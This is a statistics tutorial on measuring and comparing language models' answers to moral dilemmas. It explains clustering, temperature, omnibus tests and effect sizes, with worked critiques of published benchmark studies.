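*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire designed for people, who rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, the duty to help everyone equally even when it requires personal sacrifice. Four concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. The researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and ran each version ten times per statement at temperature 0.5. This produced 540 replies per model, 300 on beneficence and 240 on harm. The researchers concluded that most models reject instrumental harm and endorse impartial beneficence more strongly than people do.

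Each model had one average for beneficence and one for harm, which made 30 measurements in all. Marraffini and colleagues excluded five of them because the replies varied too much, choosing the cut-off by looking at a histogram. The five had standard deviations of at least 2.28, and the other 25 had standard deviations of at most 1.85. They interpreted a high standard deviation as a sign that the model contradicted itself on the same statement.

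However, the standard deviation covers all the replies to all the statements in a group. If a model always strongly agreed with two of the harm statements and always strongly disagreed with the other two, its standard deviation would be 3, and the rule would exclude it despite its perfect consistency. The rule would also exclude a model that always chose "7", whether "7" meant strong agreement or strong disagreement. Finding the cause of a high standard deviation requires separate variances for statements, wordings and runs.

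One of the benchmark's statistically significant results concerns a 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. Its average on the harm statements was 3.03, with a standard deviation of 1.45, compared with 3.31 and 1.22 for a sample of 282 people. If the model's 240 replies were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.45²/240 + 1.22²/282) = 0.118

The difference of 0.28 is 2.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the 240 replies concern only four statements, with 60 replies to each. This clustering multiplies the first term under the square root by 1 + 59ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in the model's replies that lies between statements. If ρ is just 0.012 or so, this factor is 1.73 and the difference falls to 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance. With the ICC of 0.258 from *Who Gets Named*, the difference would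 be only 0.7 standard errors.

The true ICC is probably well above 0.012. Oliver and colleagues found ICCs of 0.51 to 0.77 when models repeatedly rated moral scenarios, although mixing six wordings would make replies to the same statement less alike. The published test may also have used different data from this calculation, since the same formula gives a p-value of about 0.004 for Llama 3 70B on beneficence, which the paper does not mark as significant. The researchers may have averaged over the six wordings before testing, but that would still leave ten averages for each statement.

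Treating the four statements as fixed is reasonable for a claim about GPT-3.5's score on this questionnaire, since the people in the sample answered the same statements. But Marraffini and colleagues suggest that models' moral preferences extend beyond these four. To test this, they had GPT-4 write 90 new statements, had three experts review them, and gave them to nine models. New statements are much better evidence for a general claim than further runs. The models' averages on the old and new statements were mostly similar, but the researchers tested only for differences larger than one point, and GPT-3.5 was not among the nine. These results therefore can't support a gap of 0.28 between GPT-3.5 and people.

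Some of the benchmark's other results are much more robust. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.53 on the harm statements. Even if all 60 of its replies to each statement were identical, so that ρ was 1, its average would be 2.7 standard errors below the human average.

### Are separate calls independent?

Marraffini and colleagues justify assuming independence in one of their tests by arguing that the model generates each response separately. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, argues that separate generation is not enough, because all replies from one model version share the same parameters, training history and system-level constraints. Lin gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 completions at temperature 1.0 as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, and so gets confidence intervals that are too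 narrow.

Whether fresh calls are independent depends on what is already known. Lin accepts that they may be conditionally independent, meaning independent once the model, prompt and settings are given. This position is compatible with the objection that fresh calls are independent because no call has access to another and all of them draw from the same distribution.

Suppose a model answers Yes 90% of the time on one dilemma and 10% of the time on another. Someone who knows these rates and which dilemma is in use cannot use one answer to better predict the next. Someone who knows only that two runs used the same dilemma should expect their answers to match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for runs on dilemmas drawn separately at random. The runs are therefore independent when the dilemma and its rate are known but have an ICC of 0.64 when they are not, although the model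 behaves identically in both cases. Zhang and Martinez use this structure in their statistical model, where each item has its own rate and repeated judgments are independent given that rate but correlated across the whole dataset.

Lin's objection therefore applies to broader claims, not to the intervals for a single cell. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the unit of observation, which is a single reply, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently. The experimental unit for a claim about prompts is the prompt. If the claim is about language models in general, the unit is the model, so thousands of replies from one model count as a single case. The 15 models in the Greatest Good Benchmark would count as at most 15 cases, and arguably fewer, because they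 come from seven developers.

### Lowering the temperature

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise from random replies, unless the lower temperature is itself the subject of the study. In the example with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, suppose the model answers in a single token. At temperature 0, it always gives its more likely answer, so every rate above 0.5 becomes 1 and every rate below 0.5 becomes 0. The variation between runs disappears, but Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

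With ten dilemmas, the standard error for dilemmas of this kind is then √(0.25/10), or 0.158, the same as a single run per dilemma would give at temperature 1. With 100 runs per dilemma at temperature 1, it would be 0.092. Lowering the temperature has moved all the noise between runs into differences between dilemmas, which repeated runs can't reduce.

Sampling at temperature 0 can also bias the average. Suppose a model's rates of utilitarian answers at temperature 1 are spread evenly across dilemmas from 1/3 to 1, so they average 2/3. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the quarter of rates below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1. The average rises to 3/4, which makes the model appear about 8 percentage points more utilitarian.

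Marraffini and colleagues also ran their benchmark at temperature 0. GPT-3.5's standard deviation on the harm statements was 1.51, slightly higher than the 1.45 at temperature 0.5. Replies to an identical prompt should barely differ at temperature 0, so nearly all of this spread must come from differences between statements and wordings. The model's average also fell from 3.03 to 2.83, a shift about 70% as large as the 0.28 difference between the model and people.

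Temperature may matter less for ranking models than for estimating their rates. Didenko and colleagues tested 11 of their models at both temperature 0 and each vendor's recommended setting, and the rank order was largely the same.

### Too few dilemmas

Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many clusters (here, dilemmas). With few dilemmas, they are too small on average, because the dilemmas' rates lie closer to their own average than to the average of the population they came from. The simplified formula above doesn't correct for this, so its standard errors are about 5% too small for ten dilemmas. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too low, because the standard error is a rough estimate. If the dilemmas' rates follow a normal distribution, nominal 95% intervals cover the true value about 90% of the time with ten dilemmas, 81% with four and 60% with two.

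The standard remedy is to divide by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance of the dilemma averages, and to take the multiplier from the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The multiplier is 2.26 for ten dilemmas, 3.18 for four and 12.7 for two. The margin in the worked example grows from 18 to 21 percentage points. With four statements, the worst-case difference between Gemini 1.5 Pro and people is 2.7 standard errors, which is below the threshold of 3.18. For GPT-4o-mini's two dilemmas, the simplified formula gives 53.5% plus or minus 63 points, and the corrected one gives plus or minus 581. This margin is wider than the whole percentage scale because two dilemmas provide very little information about the average over all dilemmas.

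Resampling doesn't solve the problem. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that correctly resamples whole clusters instead of single replies. But resampling ten dilemmas gives essentially the same standard error as the simplified formula, so it is too small for the same reason.

The t-distribution also relies on roughly normal dilemma averages, but real rates often bunch near 0% and 100%. Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian alternative for yes/no data. Each cluster's rate is drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ, and a second parameter, d, controls how similar the rates are. The ICC in this model is 1/(1 + d), so the evenly spread rates in the worked example correspond to θ = 0.5 and d = 2. A program draws many pairs of θ and d from their priors, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted θ values.

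In simulations with known rates, this was the only method tested that had the right coverage at every sample size. Ordinary and clustered normal intervals both covered the true value too rarely in small samples. The Bayesian method had an advantage because, as in the simpler simulation, the data came from its own model and priors. The comparison also did not include intervals based on the t-distribution.

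There is no agreed minimum number of clusters. Lin warns that conventional clustered standard errors can be too small with fewer than about 20 clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a standard threshold of about 50, and false-positive rates of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters, instead of the nominal 5%. Lin advises treating comparisons as essentially descriptive when there are fewer than about five independent models. If the same rule were applied to dilemmas, comparisons based on the two classic trolley cases or the four harm statements in the Greatest Good Benchmark would also be essentially descriptive.

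## Omnibus tests of whether any models differ

Four models make six pairs. If all four had the same Yes rate and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, at least one pair would look significant about 20% of the time. With five models, this rises to about 29%. An omnibus test checks all the models at once for any difference, so the chance of a false alarm stays at 5%.

A significant omnibus test doesn't show which models differ, so researchers usually follow it with pairwise comparisons, which still need a correction. If one model of five is very different and the other four are identical, the omnibus test will nearly always be significant, and uncorrected comparisons among the four identical models will produce at least one false positive 20% of the time.

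The right test depends on the data:

| Test | Data | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square or exact test | Counts of each answer from each model, from independent calls | All models have the same answer probabilities |
| Cochran's Q | One Yes or No from each model on each of several dilemmas | On each dilemma, all models are equally likely to answer Yes |
| Friedman | One rating or Yes rate from each model on each dilemma | On each dilemma, every ranking of the models is equally likely |
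| Kruskal–Wallis | One number for each independent unit, in several groups | All groups have the same distribution |
| Likelihood-ratio test in a mixed logistic model | Single replies, labelled by model and dilemma | All models have the same average log-odds of a Yes |

### Counts from one dilemma

In Himmelreich's 100 runs of the original trolley prompt, GPT-4o answered Yes 14 times, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini 100 times each, and o3 86 times. If all four models shared one rate, the best estimate of it would be 300/400, or 75%. Each model should then have given about 75 Yes replies and 25 others. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed counts (O) and expected counts (E), each divided by the expected count:

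χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

GPT-4o contributes 61²/75 + 61²/25, or 198.5, and the total for all four models is 271.6. If the null hypothesis is true and the expected counts are large, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with (models − 1) × (answer categories − 1) degrees of freedom, or 3 here. Chance alone would then produce a value above 7.81 only 5% of the time. A value of 271.6 has a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁸.

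The choice of categories changes the hypothesis being tested. On the original footbridge prompt, the models had similar Yes counts (0, 7, 2 and 5), and a test of Yes against everything else gives a statistic of 8.6 (p ≈ 0.035). A test of all four categories gives 245.2 on 9 degrees of freedom because the models differed much more in their other answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini nearly always answered No, while o3-mini refused 86 times.

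On the neutral trolley wording, the Yes counts were 99, 100, 100 and 97, with the models in the same order. The statistic is 6.06 and the p-value is about 0.11. However, the approximation used for the p-value is unreliable when expected counts fall below about 5, and here the expected number of other replies is only 1 per model.

With ten times as many calls and the same percentages, the statistic would be 60.6 and the p-value about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The expected counts would be large enough, but the models would still differ by at most three percentage points. At fixed percentages, the statistic grows in proportion to the number of calls, and about 129 per model would have been enough to exceed the 7.81 threshold. Researchers can therefore reach significance by making enough calls whenever the true rates are not exactly equal. The p-value is a poor guide to the size of the difference, which needs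 a separate measure such as Cramér's V.

### Exact tests

An exact test avoids the approximation. It lists every table with the same totals as the observed one and calculates each table's probability under the null hypothesis. The p-value is the total probability of all tables that are no more likely than the observed one.

For the neutral wording, four of the 400 replies were not Yes. If the models had identical rates, these four replies could have fallen in five patterns:

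| Non-Yes replies per model, in any order | Probability | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9.5% | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 56.5% | 2.02 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 14.0% | 4.04 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 (observed) | 18.5% | 6.06 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5% | 12.12 |

The exact p-value is 18.5% + 1.5%, or 0.20, nearly twice the approximate one.

The table also shows a weakness of exact tests on sparse data. The test could reach significance only if all four replies came from one model. Its chance of a false alarm was therefore 1.5% instead of 5%, which made it less likely to detect a real difference. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* simulated 10,000 comparisons between two groups of ten and likewise found only a few distinct p-values.

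Larger tables have too many possible arrangements to list. A program can instead draw random tables with the same totals and count how many are at least as extreme as the real one. *A Generalized Model to Estimate the Statistical Power in Mitochondrial Disease Studies* did this for genetic data and got results very similar to those of the chi-square test.

### One answer per dilemma

When models answer the same dilemmas, a chi-square test on their totals ignores the matching. Cochran's Q uses it. In this invented example, 1 stands for Yes and 0 for No:

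| Dilemma | Model A | Model B | Model C | Yes replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

With k models, column totals C, row totals R and N Yes replies in all, the formula is

Q = (k − 1)(k ΣC² − N²) / (kN − ΣR²)

Here ΣC² is 42 and ΣR² is 22, so Q = 2 × (126 − 100)/(30 − 22), or 6.5. Under a chi-square distribution with k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.039. An ordinary chi-square test on the totals gives a statistic of 5.85 and a p-value of about 0.054. Q is larger because it removes the variation between dilemmas. Dilemmas 1 and 6, on which all the models agree, have no effect on Q.

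The apparent significance is an artefact of the approximation. Only four dilemmas divide the models, and in each of them the odd answer could have come from any of the three, which makes 3⁴ = 81 equally likely arrangements. Six of these give a Q of 6.5 and none gives a higher value, so the exact p-value is 6/81, or 0.074. With these row totals, no pattern of answers could have been significant at the 5% level. (The exact p-value for the unpaired totals is 0.11, so the matching does help.)

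Analysis of variance (ANOVA), a common test for differences between averages, is a poor fit for such data because it assumes a continuous outcome, normal errors with equal variances and independent observations. For these reasons, *Peruvian License Plate Recognition at the Edge* uses Q instead to compare several recognition systems on the same plates.

Ding and colleagues published a table of this kind for trolley scenarios but reported no test of it. The table has one answer to each of 27 scenarios from each of 15 model configurations, some of which are reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model. Yes rates range from 56% to 74%, but Q is about 16 on 14 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.3), so the data are compatible with equal overall rates.

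The configurations were unanimous on only 11 of the 27 scenarios. Q can still be non-significant because it tests whether some models answer Yes more often overall, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. The approximation assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, which is doubtful when some pairs are versions of one model.

### Runs are not matched rows

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used Cochran's Q to test for differences between framings of a dilemma instead of between models. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each dilemma had four framings, including "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store", with 30 runs per framing. They ran a separate test for each of the 224 combinations of model and dilemma.

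Q requires each row to contain matched answers. Elkins and Chun treat the shared dilemma as the matching unit, but each test covers only one dilemma, so the only possible rows are run numbers, and run 7 of one framing has no connection to run 7 of another. Suppose a model endorses the action in 15 of 30 runs under one framing and 21 of 30 under a second. Q can range from 1.5 (p = 0.22) to 6 (p = 0.014), depending on how the runs are paired. An ordinary chi-square test, which ignores the order of the runs, always gives 2.5 (p = 0.11).

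The mistake probably didn't inflate the results. When runs are independent, an arbitrary pairing doesn't raise the rate of false alarms, and Q tends to be smaller than chi-square when the framings really differ. For example, if the endorsement rates were 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%, Q would be 90 and chi-square 120. Elkins and Chun report significant framing effects in 61.9% of combinations after correcting for multiple tests. No whole number of combinations out of 224 gives that percentage (138 is 61.6% and 139 is 62.1%), so they may have left some out, perhaps those where every reply was the same and Q is 0/0.

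### Ratings and rates on the same dilemmas

The Friedman test works for ratings, or for Yes rates from many runs. It ranks the k models within each of b dilemmas and adds up each model's ranks to get a rank sum R:

χ² = 12/(bk(k + 1)) × ΣR² − 3b(k + 1)

The statistic has k − 1 degrees of freedom. If every rating is 0 or 1, the tie-corrected formula is identical to Cochran's Q.

Himmelreich's 1,000-run cells provide an example with two dilemmas, the trolley and footbridge problems. GPT-4o had the lowest Yes rate on both, so it ranks 1 on each. The trolley and footbridge ranks were 4 and 2 for o3-mini, 3 and 3 for GPT-4o-mini, and 2 and 4 for o3. The rank sums are 2 for GPT-4o and 6 for each of the other models, which gives a statistic of 3.6. The p-value is 0.31 by the approximation and 0.46 by exact calculation.

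The test's main weakness is that ranks discard the size of the differences. On the trolley problem, o3-mini's lead of 0.8 percentage points over GPT-4o-mini counts as much as o3's lead of 57 points over GPT-4o.

### Shuffling model labels

A permutation test can use the rates themselves. It asks how often differences as large as the observed ones would arise if the model names were arbitrary labels:

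1. Calculate each model's Yes rate on each dilemma, then its average over all dilemmas.
2. Calculate the variance of these averages. This is the test statistic.
3. Within each dilemma, shuffle the model labels at random. All of a model's runs on that dilemma move together, as a single rate.
4. Recalculate the averages and their variance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
6. Count the shuffles whose variance is at least as large as the original, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

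With few dilemmas, a program can check every possible shuffle, so nothing needs to be added to the counts when calculating the p-value. For the trolley and footbridge rates, there are 24 distinct ways to pair the four models' labels on one dilemma with those on the other. Six of these pairings produce a variance at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 6/24, or 0.25. The trolley counts alone give a chi-square of 1,994. Both results are correct, but the chi-square test covers one prompt in one session, while the permutation test checks whether the differences between models carry over from one dilemma to another.

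The number of dilemmas limits how small the p-value can be. With k models and d dilemmas, the minimum is 1/(k!)^(d − 1), where k! is the number of ways to order the models. For four models, this is 0.042 with two dilemmas and 0.0017 with three. With one dilemma, the minimum is 1 regardless of the number of runs.

The test assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping labels would not change the distribution of the data if the null hypothesis were true. *Early and Late Buzzards*, a paper on wildlife statistics, notes that permutation tests are exact under this condition even in small samples. Two models can have equal average rates without being exchangeable. If one model's rates are mostly near 0% or 100% and another's are near 50%, a significant result could reflect the difference in spread.

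### Groups of models

The Kruskal–Wallis test compares independent groups, so it doesn't suit models that answered the same dilemmas. It can compare groups of models if each model supplies one number. The test ranks all N units together, adds up the ranks R in each group of size n, and calculates

H = 12/(N(N + 1)) × Σ(R²/n) − 3(N + 1)

The degrees of freedom are the number of groups minus one. Elkins and Chun gave each of their 16 models a sensitivity score, based on the largest gap between its endorsement rates under different framings. They then compared eight US commercial models, four Chinese models and four small open-source ones. The rank sums are 56, 23 and 57, which give

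H = 12/(16 × 17) × (56²/8 + 23²/4 + 57²/4) − 51 = 7.96

This matches the published value, and the p-value is 0.019. The open-source models were the most sensitive to framing.

The test treats the 16 models as independent, but they include three versions of GPT-5, two of Claude 4.5 and two of Grok 4.1. Related models tend to behave alike, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Elkins and Chun also warn that all their open-source models have only 1 to 4 billion parameters (learned numbers), so the result can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of size.

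Their companion study, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), reports an H of 18.7 for 23 models, which doesn't fit its own pairwise results. According to its Mann–Whitney U statistics, which count the pairs of models that break the general pattern, a US model was more sensitive than an open-source one in 2 pairs, and a Chinese model was more sensitive than an open-source one in 4. With the stated group sizes of 8, 7 and 8, these counts determine the rank sums closely enough to put H at about 12. The p-value would then be about 0.002, so the conclusion still holds.

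### Regression models

A mixed logistic model is a multilevel model for yes/no replies. For model m on dilemma i, it sets

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βₘ + uᵢ + vₘᵢ

The left side is the log-odds of a Yes. The β terms are the differences between models, u is a random baseline for each dilemma, and v lets the differences between models vary from dilemma to dilemma. To test whether any models differ, a researcher fits the equation with and without the β terms and compares the two log-likelihoods, which measure how well each version fits. Twice the difference between them roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of models minus one.

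Leaving out v can make the test badly wrong, because the equation then assumes that the gap between two models is the same on every dilemma and counts every extra run as new evidence about that gap. In Himmelreich's data, GPT-4o-mini answered Yes more often than o3 on the trolley problem but less often on the footbridge problem. The method's other main weakness is that it needs enough dilemmas to estimate how much u and v vary.

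When each respondent answers each scenario only once, v isn't needed. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed people this way, showing each participant a single version of each scenario. Its regression used random baselines for participants and scenarios to allow for differences among both.

An analysis can also treat models as random participants. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of conditional sentences, gave each person and each language model a random baseline. Removing these baselines worsened the fit by a chi-square of 1,264 on 1 degree of freedom. This is an omnibus test of whether any participants differ, including the people as well as the models.

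A likelihood-ratio test is valid only if one version of the equation is a special case of the other, as when the only change is dropping the β terms. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* used such tests to choose between random effects, not to check whether its six models differed in how much group discussion raised their utilitarian ratings. The estimated increases in log-odds range from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

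Another statistic named after Cochran, used in meta-analysis, can test whether the increases differ between models using only the published estimates. It sums each model's squared distance from the weighted average, divided by its squared standard error. The sum is 36.6 on 5 degrees of freedom, so the increases almost certainly differ if the standard errors are right. The standard errors may be too small, since each model's ratings come from repeated trials on the same dilemmas. *An accurate test for homogeneity of odds ratios based on Cochran's Q-statistic* reports that the chi-square approximation for this statistic is also poor in small or moderate studies, especially for probabilities outside 0.3 to 0.7.

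### A test whose assumptions held

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 short medical dilemmas, three times each. The Yes rates were 44.4% for DeepSeek-R1, 42.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38.9% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16.7% for Llama-3-8B. They used a generalised estimating equation, here a form of logistic regression with standard errors clustered by dilemma. The test of whether any of the five models differed gave a chi-square of 23.3 on 4 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.0001).

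Simpler tests of the same data show why the method matters:

| Data | Test | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All 897 valid replies | Ordinary chi-square | 39.1 |
| One majority verdict per model and dilemma | Ordinary chi-square | 13.3 |
| The same verdicts, matched by dilemma | Cochran's Q | 27 to 33 |

The first test treats three nearly identical runs as independent evidence, which makes the statistic too large. The ordinary test of majority verdicts corrects this but ignores the matching, which makes the statistic too small. Cochran's Q deals with both problems. (Its exact value depends on how the other models answered one case that Claude refused, which the published figures don't reveal.)

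The published test's assumptions look reasonable. Its 60 dilemmas exceed the threshold of about 50 clusters that Didenko and colleagues cite, and no model's overall rate is close to 0% or 100%. But the significant result depends on Llama-3-8B, by far the weakest of the five models. After correction, Mitsuyama and colleagues found significant differences only in pairs that included it. The omnibus test therefore doesn't show that the four stronger models differ in how often they endorse an action.

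### Cells at 0% or 100%

Logistic regression can fail to give a finite estimate when a language model always gives the same answer, a problem called separation. For example, o3-mini answered Yes in all 100 runs of the original trolley prompt. The log-odds of a 100% rate are infinite, so the fit keeps improving as o3-mini's coefficient grows.

Software typically stops at some large number, sometimes without printing a warning. If it stops at log-odds of 20, the standard error is about 2,200. A Wald test, which divides an estimate by its standard error, then gives a z of 0.01 and a p-value of 0.99 for the comparison of o3-mini with GPT-4o. A reader could conclude from this output that there is no evidence of a difference, even though one model answered Yes 100 times and the other 14 times.

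There are several remedies:

- **Use a likelihood-ratio test.** The likelihood approaches a finite limit even when the coefficient doesn't. For the four models on the original prompt, the statistic is 287.9, close to the chi-square of 271.6. This doesn't solve the problem of small expected counts. On the neutral wording, the same test gives a p-value of 0.08, further from the exact 0.20 than the chi-square test's 0.11.
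- **Penalise extreme coefficients.** David Firth proposed a widely used penalty in 1993. In a regression that contains only a separate rate for each model, it amounts to adding half a Yes and half a non-Yes to each model's counts. O3-mini's odds become 100.5 to 0.5, or 201 to 1, and its difference from GPT-4o is 7.1 in log-odds, with a standard error of 1.4.
- **Use a Bayesian model.** A prior that makes very large coefficients unlikely has a similar effect and also works in mixed models.
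- **Avoid log-odds.** Exact and permutation tests need no coefficients, so separation doesn't affect them.

The penalty and the prior give usable tests, but they also largely determine the estimated size of the difference. Adding one reply of each kind instead of half a reply would reduce o3-mini's odds from 201:1 to 101:1 on the same data. It is therefore better to report the difference in percentage points alongside any odds ratio.

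Dropping the problematic cells is a bad solution because it removes the models with the most definite answers. On the original trolley prompt, only GPT-4o and o3 would remain.

Treating dilemmas as random effects solves part of the problem. A dilemma on which every language model always answers Yes then gets a finite baseline, because the regression pulls its estimate towards the average of the other dilemmas. But a language model that answers Yes to every dilemma still has an infinite coefficient, unless the researcher adds a penalty or a prior, or treats the language models as random effects too.

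## Effect sizes and pairwise comparisons between models

After an omnibus test shows that some models differ, effect sizes measure by how much. Common effect sizes can rank the same differences in opposite orders.

### Four measures for yes/no answers

Pfeffer and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered Yes in 41.5% of runs on the trolley problem and o1-mini in 99.2%. On the footbridge dilemma, the rates were 0% and 40.1%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' rates, four measures of the difference are:

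| Measure | Formula | Trolley | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 100 × (p₂ − p₁) | 57.7 | 40.1 |
| Odds ratio | [p₂/(1 − p₂)] / [p₁/(1 − p₁)] | 175 | infinite |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁ | 1.56 | 1.37 |
| Cramér's V | √(χ²/(N × m)) | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The percentage-point difference is the easiest to interpret. If 100 users sent the trolley prompt to each model, about 58 more would get a Yes from o1-mini than from GPT-4o. But the difference doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 0% to 5% means that a model has begun to endorse something it never endorsed before, while few users would notice a rise from 45% to 50%. The difference also depends on which replies are counted. Among replies that contain a choice, the trolley gap shrinks to 42.5 points and the footbridge gap grows to 67.4, so the footbridge gap becomes the larger one.

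o1-mini's rate of Yes answers is only 2.4 times as high as the other model's, even though the odds ratio is 175. The odds ratio is so large because only eight of o1-mini's 1,000 replies were not Yes. With four such replies instead of eight, the odds ratio would double to 351, while the difference in Yes rates would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 86 to 355. On the footbridge dilemma, the odds ratio is infinite because GPT-4o never answered Yes, but a single Yes in 1,000 replies would have reduced it to about 670.

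The magnitude of Cohen's h ranges from 0 to π (about 3.14). Its arcsine transformation stretches both ends of the percentage scale so that the variance of a transformed rate is about 1/n, whatever the rate. This makes h convenient for calculating sample sizes but hard to interpret, because a rise from 0% to 1% has the same h (0.20) as a rise from 50% to 60%.

Cramér's V is √(χ²/(N × m)), where N is the total number of replies and m is the smaller of the number of models minus one and the number of answer categories minus one. It ranges from 0 to 1 and works for any number of models and categories. Dividing by N removes the chi-square statistic's tendency to grow with the number of replies. For the four models that Himmelreich tested, V is 0.82 on the original trolley wording and 0.12 on the neutral one. A V of 0.12 is barely above chance, since four identical models with 100 runs each would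 have a V of about 0.08 on average.

V doesn't show which models differ or in which direction. Removing GPT-4o lowers V from 0.82 to 0.31. V also depends on how the answers are categorized. For the original footbridge wording, it is 0.15 when answers are grouped into Yes and everything else, and 0.45 when No, Other and N/A are separate categories.

### Ratings and the standardised difference

Researchers often compare ratings using the standardised mean difference, or Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual ratings. It allows comparisons between scales with different units, but it can be very large even for a small difference in averages when a model's ratings hardly vary between runs.

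Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models from nine vendors whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 50 runs for each of the four versions. These are some of the results for abuse, with d calculated from the published t-statistics:

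| Model | Woman | Man | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 5.06 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 5.52 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 | undefined |

Mistral's gap is more than twice as large as Fable's, but its d is less than half as large because its ratings varied more. Their standard deviation was 2.1, compared with about 0.3 for Fable, which nearly always answered 5. Qwen3.6 has the clearest difference in the study and the largest gap the scale allows, with 50 ratings of 1 for one version and 50 ratings of 7 for the other. Because its ratings did not vary within either version, the standard deviation is zero, and neither d nor the t-test can be computed. Bolzoni and Capraro therefore also ran a rank-based test, which gave z = −9.95.

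In a study of people, the standard deviation mostly reflects disagreement between participants, and a d of 0.83 means that the average member of one group rates the act higher than about 80% of the other group does. In repeated runs of one model, the standard deviation reflects only the randomness of its replies. Lowering the temperature would usually reduce this standard deviation and so increase d, even if the average ratings stayed the same. Reporting the gap in scale points avoids this problem. Where people have answered the same question, researchers could also divide the gap by the standard deviation of the human ratings.

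### "Small" and "large"

Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large values of both d and h. He meant them as rough conventions for behavioural research, where people differ a lot and measurements are noisy. By these conventions, Fable's gap of a quarter of a scale point is large and Mistral's gap of two-thirds of a point is small.

The conventions also fit models' yes/no answers poorly. On the original trolley wording, GPT-4o answered Yes in 14 of 100 runs and GPT-4o-mini in all 100, which gives an h of 2.37, about three times the threshold for a large effect. On the neutral wording, h for the same two models is 0.20.

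A model's own variation over time is a more useful benchmark. GPT-4o's drop from 41.5% to 30.3% on the trolley prompt between the two studies has an h of 0.23, and its further drop to 14% nine days later has an h of 0.40. A difference of 0.4 between two models measured in separate sessions is therefore no larger than the change seen in a single snapshot.

### Paired comparisons

Miller gives two formulas for the standard error of the difference between models A and B. If the models answered different questions, it is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If they answered the same questions, it is

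√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Pairing helps when r is positive, but not with repeated runs of a single prompt, which have no natural pairs.

For example, on Himmelreich's four footbridge wordings, o3-mini answered Yes in 2, 2, 71 and 53 of 100 runs each, and o3 in 5, 6, 43 and 9. The differences are −3, −4, 28 and 44 percentage points, and average 16. Treating the two sets of rates as unrelated gives a standard error of 19.9 points, and pairing them by wording reduces it to 11.9. With only four wordings, the 95% interval still runs from −21.5 to 54.0 points, so the data don't establish which model would answer Yes more often across wordings of this kind. Pooling all 400 runs per model would put the same difference 5.5 standard errors from zero.

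McNemar's test is the paired test for one Yes or No from each model on each dilemma. It ignores the dilemmas on which the models agree. If b is the number on which only the first model answered Yes and c is the number on which only the second did, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

with 1 degree of freedom. This is Cochran's Q for two models. In the invented table of six dilemmas in the previous section, Model A answered Yes and Model C answered No on four, and the reverse never happened. The statistic is 4 and the p-value is 0.046. The exact version asks how often four fair coin tosses would all land on the same side, which gives 0.125. It can't reach significance at the 5% level unless the models disagree on at least six dilemmas.

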